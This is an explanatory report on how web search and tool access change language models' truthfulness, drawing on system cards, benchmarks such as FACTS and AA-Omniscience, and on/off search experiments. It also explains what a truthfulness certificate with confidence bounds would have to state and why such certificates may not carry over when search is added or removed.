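# How search and tool access change a language model's truthfulness, and whether truthfulness certificates carry over

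## How a model answers with and without sources, and what a truthfulness certificate states

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text, one word or part of a word at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can answer a factual question closed-book, using only what it learned in training, or search-enabled, with a search tool it may choose to call. Search-enabled models invent fewer facts than closed-book models, but they can misreport a page, cite a page that does not support the claim, or repeat a falsehood they found.

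Developers and outside testers measure a model's truthfulness by asking it a set of questions and counting the errors. Their result describes one configuration, meaning the model version together with its tools, search index, instructions and settings. Other people may use the model in a different configuration. A hospital might turn search off to keep patients' details from leaving the hospital, and a company might add search to a model that its developer tested without it. A result transfers if it remains true after such a change. Whether it transfers depends on what can go wrong when the model answers with sources and when it answers without them.

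### One question, two routes

In December 2026, for example, the correct answer to "Who is the mayor of New York City?" is Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Eric Adams in January of that year.

A closed-book model is given only the question. It uses the numerical weights it learned in training to compute how likely each possible next word is, picks one, appends it and repeats, without looking anything up. If its training ended in 2025 and it is asked who the mayor of New York is, its most likely answer is "Eric Adams", which is out of date. If the question is about the mayor of a village that hardly appears in the training text, the model may still produce a name, because a name usually follows such a question. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves a lower bound on how often this second kind of error occurs. The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and to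 a model that has only learned to predict text, with probabilities that match the frequencies in that text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur exactly once in the training data, such a model will get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

Answering with search takes more steps, which OpenAI describes for its own models in its developer documentation on web search. The model first decides whether to search. In OpenAI's newer programming interface it may choose not to, while the search models in the older interface always search before they reply. A model that skips a search it needed gives the stale closed-book answer, and users may assume it searched. Searching for questions that don't need it can also make answers worse, according to *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which the model directs its own searches.

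Next the model writes a query. "New York mayor biography" may return pages from any year. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that questions with two parts are more error-prone, because a mistake about the linking fact sends every later search towards a coherent answer about the wrong subject. If someone asks for the mayor of the city where the United Nations has its headquarters, a model that wrongly picks Geneva, home of the UN's European office, will then find accurate pages about Geneva instead of New York.

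The search system then returns passages from its index. Errors at this step arise outside the model. The index may lack the right page, hold an old copy, or contain poisoned content, which is false material that someone published or planted so that a search system would find and repeat it. The model can open some of the pages, search for words within them, and choose which to rely on. It can rely on the wrong page or treat repetition as confirmation; Huang warns that several retrieved pages may all derive from one article.

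Retrieval places the text of the chosen passages in the model's input, next to the question, and the model then writes its answer word by word, as it does without retrieval. Nothing forces it to follow the passages. It can still answer "Eric Adams" from training when the passages name Mamdani, and Mishra and colleagues describe a tendency to ignore relevant material in the middle of a long input. The model can also cite a page that does not contain the claim, or fabricate a citation to something that does not exist. The citations often show readers only some of the pages the model consulted. OpenAI's interface keeps a separate list of every address consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations.

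A model may repeat this loop many times before it stops, and each round starts from the input left by the previous one, including any mistakes. So the wrong answer "Eric Adams" could come from a skipped search, a poor query, an old page or a misread new one. Huang describes three manipulations that distinguish such causes. An experimenter can give the model a verified passage, replace it with a plausible false one, or move the same passage to another place in the input. The error came from finding evidence if the verified passage corrects it, and from using evidence if it doesn't.

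### Correct, faithful and supported

Three terms distinguish these failures. An answer is correct if it is true of the world, whatever the sources contain. It is faithful if it is consistent with the text the model received, whether or not that text is true. A claim is supported if the page cited for it backs it up. The mayor question illustrates the combinations that matter most in practice.

| Text the model received | Answer and citation | Correct | Faithful | Supported |
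|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city's up-to-date page on Mayor Mamdani | Mamdani, citing that page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An old profile of "the current mayor, Eric Adams" | Adams, citing the profile | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same old profile | Mamdani, citing the profile | Yes | No | No |
| The city's up-to-date page and a tourist guide with no mention of the mayor | Mamdani, citing the tourist guide | Yes | Yes | No |
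| The city's up-to-date page | Adams, citing that page | No | No | No |

A grader who checks only whether the cited page supports the answer will accept the false answer based on the old profile, while one who checks only whether the answer is true will accept the one citing the tourist guide. Whether an answer is correct also depends on how the question is worded. Huang, who uses a similar office-holder example, notes that "who held the office according to this document?" calls for the old name, so the same reply would then be correct.

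Making a model rely more on its sources can make it less truthful. Huang describes methods that boost the words a source passage makes more probable. If the passage contains a wrong date, these methods may boost that date, making the answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

A closed-book answer has no supplied text to be faithful to, so testers mostly score whether it is correct and whether any references the model gives from memory exist. Some benchmarks already report results for each setting separately. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Google's FACTS gives separate scores for questions without search, questions with search, and answers based on a supplied document. A set of separate error rates like this is a truthfulness profile, which gives more information than the usual single "hallucination rate". A hallucination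 is generally a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, but some studies count unsupported true statements while others count only false ones.

### Abstention and calibration

A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know, and its error rate depends on how these abstentions are counted. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 30 wrong and declines 10, while model B gets 20 right and 8 wrong and declines 72. Their accuracy is 60% and 20%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a widely used closed-book test, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. That rate is 75% for A (30 of 40) and 10% for B (8 of 80). As a share of the questions each model attempted, however, wrong answers make up 33% for A and 29% for B.

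Each of these denominators is valid, but each can mislead on its own. In June 2026, the lowest hallucination rate listed by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. By the test's definition, that model declined almost every question it could not get right. Declining those questions is good, but the rate doesn't measure how many questions the model could answer.

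Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Among the answers to which a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, as long as its stated confidence is correspondingly low. Good calibration makes abstention useful because a developer can have the model withhold answers below a confidence threshold. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) calls the dangerous case a confident error, meaning a high-confidence output that is false or that answers a question the model should have declined. Search changes which questions a model should decline. For example, a model with a working search tool should answer a question about yesterday's election that it should decline when closed-book.

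### The six items of a certificate

The idea of certifying truthfulness goes back to *Truthful AI* (Owain Evans and co-authors, 2021), which proposed truthfulness standards for AI systems and institutions to judge systems against them. The paper distinguished a truthful system, which avoids stating falsehoods, from an honest one, which avoids stating what it does not believe. A system that repeats a false claim from a web page, believing it to be true, would be honest but untruthful. Outsiders can check whether a system is truthful without settling what, if anything, it believes. The paper also identified two conditions for certification that search makes harder to meet. The test questions have to match the questions people ask in use, and the system in use has to be the one that passed.

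In this report, a truthfulness certificate is a statement, with a stated level of confidence, that a specific configuration's error rate on a specific kind of question is below a stated limit. It includes the model version, the tools and settings, the kind of question, the definition of error, the limit and the confidence level.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 questions at random from a large pool, puts them to a closed-book model and finds 50 wrong answers. The observed error rate is 5%, but another draw might have produced 42 errors or 61. To get a limit, the tester looks for the highest true error rate *p* at which a result as good as this one, 50 errors or fewer, would still turn up 5% of the time:

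$$\sum_{k=0}^{50}\binom{1000}{k}p^{k}(1-p)^{1000-k}=0.05$$

The solution, about 6.3%, is the one-sided 95% upper bound by the Clopper–Pearson method, so the certificate can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 6.3%. This confidence level means that if testers repeated the procedure many times, the bound would fall below the true rate in at most 5% of the repetitions. Smaller samples give looser bounds. Five errors in 100 questions is also an observed error rate of 5%, but the bound rises to about 10.2%. To certify a rate below 5% with 1,000 questions, the tester could accept no more than 38 errors.

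*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to models that hand over questions when their stated confidence is low. With an error limit of 20%, one model, Qwen2.5-14B, earned a certificate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but only by limiting its answers to 43.6% of the questions. With a limit of 10%, no model earned a certificate on any test. A certificate for a system that may abstain therefore needs to include the share of questions answered in its definition of error. The certificate also depends on the kind of question. When the smaller Qwen2.5-7B kept a confidence threshold chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, its error rate on TruthfulQA exceeded the 20% limit by 10.8 percentage points.

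The arithmetic covers only the pool the tester drew from. In a 2026 publication summarised by ExecutiveGov, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions and accuracy across the broader population of similar questions.

It also assumes that the tester can recognise an error. Many testers now leave the grading to a second language model. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out what this does to a certificate, which they treat as a hypothesis test: start by assuming that the true error rate is at or above the limit, and certify only if the data make that assumption implausible. If the judge flags a share TPR of the wrong answers and a share FPR of the right ones, then

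$$\text{flagged rate}=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\times\text{true error rate}$$

Suppose the judge catches 60% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 1% of right ones. If it flags 50 of 1,000 answers, the true error rate is about 6.8%, which is above the 6.3% limit we would certify if we took the flags as the error count. Feng and colleagues estimate the judge's two rates on a small set of answers graded by people, and lower the pass mark to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

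Adding search disturbs most of the six items.

| Item | Closed-book example | After adding search |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One dated release | Often the same, though some products use a separate search model |
| Tools and settings | No tools, fixed instructions | Different by definition |
| Kind of question | Short factual questions from a named pool | May stay the same, but users will also ask about recent events |
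| Definition of error | A false answer | Needs to cover unsupported claims and fabricated citations too |
| Limit | 6.3% | Unknown until someone runs a new test |
| Confidence | 95% | Can stay at 95%, for the new test |

"Search on" can describe many configurations. OpenAI lets developers change what the model reads by restricting results to as many as 100 chosen sites, setting how much text from the results reaches the model, or replacing the live web with stored pages. The web also changes, so the results of a live search test can depend on the pages available on the days it was run as well as on the questions.

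Even without search, the configuration tested can differ from the one people use. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* examines a small model that runs on users' own devices, and finds that the version available to outside developers differs from the specialised one in the vendor's published benchmarks. Similarly, after the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported 39 major errors by chatbots in 2026, OpenAI and Google both replied that Full Fact had reached their models through developer channels that do not represent ordinary use. A six-item certificate would at least make clear which configuration the figures describe.

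No general certificate of this kind is in routine use. Full Fact finds no independent public-interest mechanism that systematically checks chatbots' accuracy. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues judge in *A Certification Scheme for Large Language Models-Based Applications* (2026) that current techniques for assuring such systems "remain in their infancy". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practice in AI testing is only beginning to emerge. AI agents can be certified under schemes such as AIUC-1, for which BSI, the British standards body, audits companies' controls, but such certification covers security, privacy and reliability in general. In July 2026 NAAIMES, an international network of government testing institutes, excluded tests of tool-using agents from its best-practice document because the software around the model and the test environment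 raise separate questions of method.

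## The same tests with search switched off and on

The most direct test of whether a truthfulness result transfers is to ask one model the same questions with search off and with search on. OpenAI published such a comparison in August 2025, and an independent researcher ran another a year later. In both, search lowered the error rate in nearly every case, but the size of the drop depended on the model, the questions and the search system.

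### OpenAI's system cards

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is the report on testing and safety that OpenAI published with GPT-5. It covers a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a slower family, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering. OpenAI tested the thinking models with browsing on and off because ChatGPT browses the web by default, while many developers call the models without browsing tools.

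The prompts, which call for long answers, came from two public sets. LongFact contains questions about broad concepts or about specific objects, such as people and places. FActScore contains requests for biographies of notable people. An older OpenAI model, o3, graded the answers. It listed the factual claims in each answer, looked them up on the web in batches of ten, and marked each as true, false or unsure. The error rate is the share of claims that were wrong, so one long answer can contribute many claims. The table combines OpenAI's separate charts for browsing off and browsing on.

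| Model | Concepts: off → on | Objects: off → on | Biographies: off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |

Browsing lowered the rate in 13 of the 15 comparisons, most of all for biographies. Both exceptions are in the concepts column, where the rate did not change for gpt-5-thinking-nano and rose slightly for o4-mini.

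If a certificate required fewer than 5% of the claims in biographies to be wrong, gpt-5-thinking-nano would, at these rates, pass with browsing and fail without it. No model in the table does the reverse on biographies, so the risky change here is removing search. Browsing can also change how the models rank. Without it, o3 made far fewer errors in biographies than o4-mini, but with it, o3 made slightly more. A buyer who chose o3 based on the results without browsing would get the slightly worse model for use with search.

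The method may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy with browsing. The grader checked claims against the same web that the models had searched, so if a model and the grader both relied on the same mistaken page, the grader would miss the error.

The closed-book rates in the table look low partly because the models could leave out facts they might get wrong, such as a birth date in a biography. In SimpleQA, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes as four thousand fact-seeking questions with short answers, the questions determine which facts are needed. OpenAI found that without web access, gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 40% and an accuracy of 55%, while gpt-5-main had a hallucination rate of 47% and an accuracy of 46%.

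These rates appear to be shares of all the questions, because o4-mini's accuracy of 24% and hallucination rate of 75% add up to almost 100%. Under the AA-Omniscience definition, which leaves correct answers out of the denominator, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate would rise from 40% to 89%. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini answered only 22% of the questions correctly, but it got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer about half of them.

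With browsing off, the same model got 1% to 4% of its claims wrong in long answers and 40% of the questions wrong on SimpleQA. The kind of question changed the error rate much more than browsing did. OpenAI's card has no SimpleQA result with browsing on, but other testers have used SimpleQA questions to test Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results.

References are another weak point without search. GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of its citations wrong when reviewing scientific literature, half as many as GPT-4o, according to a news report that Human Progress reposted as *OpenAI's GPT-5 Hallucinates Less than Previous Models Do*.

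For prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI reports results only with browsing on. In that setting, 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The figures were 9.6% and 11.6% for gpt-5-main, and 12.7% and 22.0% for o3. gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims per answer as o3 (7.2 against 7.7), so its lower error rates were not the result of saying much less.

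Its 4.5% is still several times the 0.7% to 1.0% it scored on the public prompts with browsing on. Different grading may explain part of that gap. Human reviewers agreed with the production grader's verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the reviewers had missed.

### What the later cards report

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, again uses prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong in each of five areas: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news.

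The overall figures are in charts that others have transcribed. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post relaying a report by Mashable, gives a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, apparently without browsing, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. Aigazine's *GPT-5.2 Slashes Hallucinations by 40%* reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. These lower figures seem to come from the browsing chart.

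If both sets of figures use the same measure, as seems likely, browsing more than halved GPT-5's rate but cut GPT-5.1's by only about 30%. GPT-5.1 would then do better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with it. GPT-5.2's rate is about 34% lower than GPT-5.1's with browsing and 14% lower without. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than for GPT-5.1, but that test was run with a search tool enabled and reasoning effort at its maximum. Developers running the model without search will probably see a smaller improvement.

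Comparing figures across cards is also risky. GPT-5 with browsing made a major error in 4.8% of its answers according to its own card, but in 7.3% according to the GPT-5.2 card. OpenAI notes that its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models. The prompts or the grader may also have changed.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's 2026 figures were measured with search on or off. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged for errors. A percentage reduction without a starting rate can't be compared with a certificate's limit.

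OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also tests Astra on conversations that users had flagged, measuring whether it makes any error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI found substantially fewer errors than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't state whether the model could browse.

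OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. The benchmark may measure how often the models misdescribe their own capabilities, rather than how often they get facts about the world wrong. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI reports that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its capabilities, and 12.2% is about three times 4.2%.

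Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI also lowered the published score to 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol on launch day, then restored the original numbers. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and setups. Variation of that size could halve or double a rate of 4.2%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can compute the upper bound that a certificate needs.

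### An independent test of four models

Kale (2025), working outside the companies that make the models, compared them with search off and on in *Look It Up*. The paper's current version reports experiments from August 2026 on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Kale started with 1,248 dated questions and kept 783 that ask for a single, unambiguous fact from before the models' training ended, such as who was president of Mozambique in 1996. In principle, a model could answer all of these from memory. Each model answered them once without search and once with permission to search up to twice, though the instructions did not encourage searching. A second set of 288 questions required a search because they covered facts that had changed since training, such as who runs a company now. An answer counted as correct only if it matched an accepted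 wording.

| Model | Older facts, search off | Older facts, search on | Recent facts, search on | Recent facts, Google results supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

On the older facts, search at least halved every model's failures. It also narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-5 led GPT-5-mini by 23 percentage points without search but by only 6 with it.

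Even with search switched on, a result on older facts would be misleading if applied to recent ones. GPT-5 failed on 9.3% of the older questions and 28.6% of the recent ones. Some failures on recent questions came from skipped searches. GPT-5-mini answered 36 of the 288 recent questions without searching and got all 36 wrong, which accounts for about 40% of its errors on that set.

The last column shows how much accuracy depends on the search system. Kale switched off the built-in search tool and always ran a Google search instead. The same model summarised the titles and snippets of the top two results, then answered from its summary. Accuracy rose by 19 to 25 points. Kale cautions that this compares two whole systems and does not isolate search engine quality. Always searching would by itself have prevented the skipped searches. But both columns describe the same models answering the same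 questions with web results, so a tester could label both "search on".

### When search spoils a right answer

The accuracy figures are net results, because search corrects some wrong answers but also changes some right ones to wrong. Kale counted both kinds of change. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the counts cover the 681 older questions on which it chose to search.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
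|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 210 | 33 |
| Wrong without search | 295 | 143 |

Search repaired 295 of 438 wrong answers, a repair rate *r* of 67.4%. It spoiled 33 of 243 right answers, a harm rate *h* of 13.6%. Haiku gained a great deal overall because it had so many wrong answers to repair. A model that already knows most of the answers has less to gain and more to lose. If *a* is the model's closed-book accuracy and it searches on every question, then

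$$\text{accuracy with search}=a(1-h)+(1-a)r$$

Search breaks even when the repairs equal the losses, meaning (1 − *a*)*r* = *ah*. Solving for *a* gives

$$a^{*}=\frac{r}{r+h}=\frac{0.674}{0.674+0.136}\approx 0.83$$

At these rates, search helps a model whose closed-book accuracy is below about 83% and hurts one above it. Only models that search would hurt at these rates could therefore earn a closed-book certificate with a strict limit, such as 5% or 10% errors. A model with 5% errors closed-book would have about 14.5% with search if it searched every time and had Haiku's repair and harm rates.

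A stronger model may be better at judging pages, which would lower *h* and raise the break-even point. Even for Haiku, sampling error in *h* alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from about 78% to 88%. Some of the 33 losses may have nothing to do with search, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. A second closed-book run would have shown how often that happens. The counts also leave out questions on which Haiku did not search, so they miss any right answers lost merely because a tool was available.

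A model can avoid some of the harm by choosing when to search, which Haiku did fairly well. Its closed-book accuracy was 36% on the questions where it later searched and about 79% on the 102 where it did not.

Kale gives similar tables for the other three models, but they conflict with the paper's own accuracy figures. For example, GPT-5's table allows a closed-book accuracy of at most 47%, but the paper reports 75.5%. Only Haiku's counts are consistent, so the break-even calculation is based on that model alone.

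Accuracy also fell as the number of searches rose. On the older questions, Haiku was right 78.6% of the time with no search, 77.7% with one and 35.1% with two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary searching can harm performance, but the questions with two searches were probably harder to begin with, because a model is more likely to search again when the first search fails. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to assign the number of searches at random.

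### Where the searches failed

Two annotators examined samples of wrong answers given after a search and labeled each with the earliest step that went wrong. The table gives the share of Haiku's errors at each step.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Poor query | 57.8% | 39.4% |
| Poor or outdated sources | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Good source, misused | 14.7% | 12.7% |

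One poor query came from a question about who led the Open Knowledge Foundation in 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO", without the year, and named a different chief executive. In the Mozambique example, the query was fine, but the model relied on a newspaper article from 1975 and named the president of that time. When asked where the latest Summer Olympics had been held, a model opened a list that included Paris in 2024 but answered Tokyo.

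For Haiku, about 85% of these failures happened before the model had adequate evidence. A closed-book test can't measure the skills that failed because it involves no queries or sources, and neither can a test that gives the model a good document.

The other models show broadly the same pattern, with misused sources the least common cause. Their percentages are less reliable. GPT-5's shares for recent facts add up to 106.8%. Kale also reports sampling 150 wrong answers per model on the older facts, but at the reported accuracies, only Haiku gave that many.

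### Search and stated confidence

For the older questions, Kale also had the models state their confidence in each answer from 0 to 1, and scored these ratings on two measures of error, where lower is better. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

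| Model | Calibration error, off → on | Brier score, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.10 → 0.17 | 0.15 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.08 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.10 → 0.27 | 0.11 → 0.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.17 → 0.33 |

Both measures got worse for all four models even though the models became more accurate. If this holds up, a developer who sets a confidence threshold for abstention with search off cannot keep using it with search on. A certificate that depends on the threshold would need a new test.

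Overconfidence alone doesn't explain the calibration errors reported with search, although Kale concludes that search makes the models overconfident. With search, GPT-5-mini was right 84.6% of the time. Had it claimed complete certainty on every question, its calibration error would have been 0.154, far below the reported 0.27. It must therefore have stated too little confidence on many answers that were right. The other three models' errors are also higher than complete certainty would have produced, though Haiku's is only just higher.

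The Brier scores are even stranger. With search on, all four models scored worse than 0.25, the score a model would get by stating 0.5 every time, even though they answered most questions correctly. Either the models began to state low confidence in correct answers, or the scores were miscalculated. The claim that search worsens calibration needs a second experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

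### Whether the best closed-book models are the best searchers

Testing one model with search off and on shows how much its errors change, but someone choosing among models also needs to know whether their ranking stays the same. Google's FACTS benchmark allows a rough check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 models on four sets of tasks, three of which are relevant here.

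The closed-book part has 2,104 short questions that reflect what many users ask about and can be answered from Wikipedia. The search part has 1,884 questions, many of which require combining several facts, and every model uses the same search tool, Brave Search. In the grounding part, the model writes a long answer based only on a supplied document, so the score mainly measures faithfulness to that document. The table gives the accuracy of seven models, with their ranks among the 15 in brackets.

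| Model | Closed-book | Search | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% (1) | 83.8% (1) | 69.0% (4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% (2) | 63.9% (13) | 74.2% (1) |
| o3 | 57.1% (4) | 74.8% (4) | 36.2% (14) |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% (5) | 77.7% (2) | 69.6% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% (9) | 60.0% (15) | 69.9% (2) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 29.0% (11) | 74.5% (5) | 61.8% (6) |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% (14) | 67.9% (7) | 58.3% (7) |

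Some models rank similarly throughout, but others change rank considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro was second closed-book and thirteenth with search. GPT-5 mini was second to last closed-book and seventh with search.

A rank correlation summarises how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Spearman's version uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For the closed-book and search scores of all 15 models, the squared differences add up to 430, which gives

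$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^{2}}{n(n^{2}-1)}=1-\frac{6\times 430}{15\times 224}\approx 0.23$$

The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.28 between closed-book and grounding scores, and 0.04 between search and grounding scores. Accuracy counts a declined question as wrong, whereas a certificate limits wrong answers. Ranking the models instead by wrong answers as a share of all questions gives a similar correlation between closed-book and search results, about 0.32.

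These correlations are weak and uncertain. With only 15 models, an observed 0.23 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. The three parts also contain different questions, so the correlations reflect the subject matter as well as the effect of search.

How Google chose the search questions probably lowered some of these correlations too. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. From one group of questions, they also removed those that a Gemini model could answer with search. For another group, the people who wrote the questions checked that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. This selection may have put Google's models of that generation at a disadvantage, and Gemini 2.5 Pro finished thirteenth and Gemini 2.5 Flash last. Without those two models, the correlation between closed-book and search scores rises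 from 0.23 to 0.47, and the correlation between search and grounding scores rises from 0.04 to 0.54. FACTS is therefore good evidence that individual models can rank differently across these tests, but not that the skills are unrelated.

Cheng and colleagues also mention that the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it on questions that describe a person or thing indirectly, such as asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of John Lennon's. This 8-point gain is much smaller than the gains of 14 to 33 points Kale found on questions that needed only one fact.

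### Current closed-book leaders

The models in the FACTS table are now at least a year old. Artificial Analysis publishes closed-book results for newer models on AA-Omniscience, which it revised in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), at 54, compared with 46 for Fable.

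By a rough calculation from these figures, Fable answers 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and declines or only partly answers the other 10% or so. Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declines or only partly answers about 37%.

The results don't show how either model would do on the same questions with search, which could affect the two differently. Carbon's unanswered questions are the obvious ones to look up. If it searched for all of them, always gave an answer and succeeded as often as Haiku did in repairing wrong answers, its right answers would rise from 59% to about 83% of all questions. Its wrong answers would also rise, from 5% to about 17%, because it would get some of the questions it used to decline wrong. A closed-book certificate limiting wrong answers to 10% of all questions would then no longer hold, even though search had made the model more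 useful.

Fable's errors are mostly on questions it chose to answer. Search can correct these errors only if the model looks things up even when it already has an answer, and a closed-book test doesn't measure how often it would.

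## Experiments that change the text the model reads

Kale's comparison of two search systems changed several things at once. Swapping the passages by hand, as Huang describes, keeps the question, the model and the instructions fixed, so any difference in the answers beyond the ordinary variation between runs must come from the passages.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, used this design on three small models. The models read different sets of five passages and answered questions such as who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You" (the answer is Tami Lynn).

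| Condition | Passages | Desired response |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Five that contain the answer | Answer |
| Degraded | Three that contain the answer and two related ones that don't | Answer |
| Missing | Five related ones that don't contain the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One altered to name Anne Archer instead of Tami Lynn, and four without an answer | Abstain |

The same method can show how much a perfect search engine would help. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains questions for which a web search returns conflicting or unhelpful pages. On a set of 254, GPT-4.1 got 20.5% right with search and 48.0% right when it received only pages that state or imply the right answer. Better search would therefore fix many of its errors, but the model would still fail on about half of the questions.

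### Incomplete text

A passage can be on the right subject without answering the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Google, calls a text sufficient if someone could give a plausible, definite answer from it. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for naming Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. A sufficient text can still be false, because the definition requires only that it provide an answer.

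Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label texts as sufficient or insufficient, and it labeled 93% of 115 test cases correctly. They also compared how often models declined to answer when they were given retrieved text and when they were not.

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

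Some decline in abstention is desirable because the text makes more questions answerable. But when the text was insufficient, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they abstained, especially on questions that required several facts. Gemini's 100% probably reflects how it reacted to the prompt more than what it knew.

Making the system abstain whenever the text is insufficient would lose many right answers, because the leading models of the time still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the missing fact in training, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions the system then answered, the share it got right rose by 2% to 10%. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, and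 the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

Supplying text can make a model abstain more often. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record did not contain, so declining was always right. Claude Haiku never declined without a record, but it declined 90.7% of the time with the full record and 99.4% with only the last visit. Three other models also declined more often with the full record than with none, though the difference was very small for GPT-4o-mini. All four declined most often with only the last visit. A record may make a missing fact easier to detect, while a longer record provides more material for a plausible answer.

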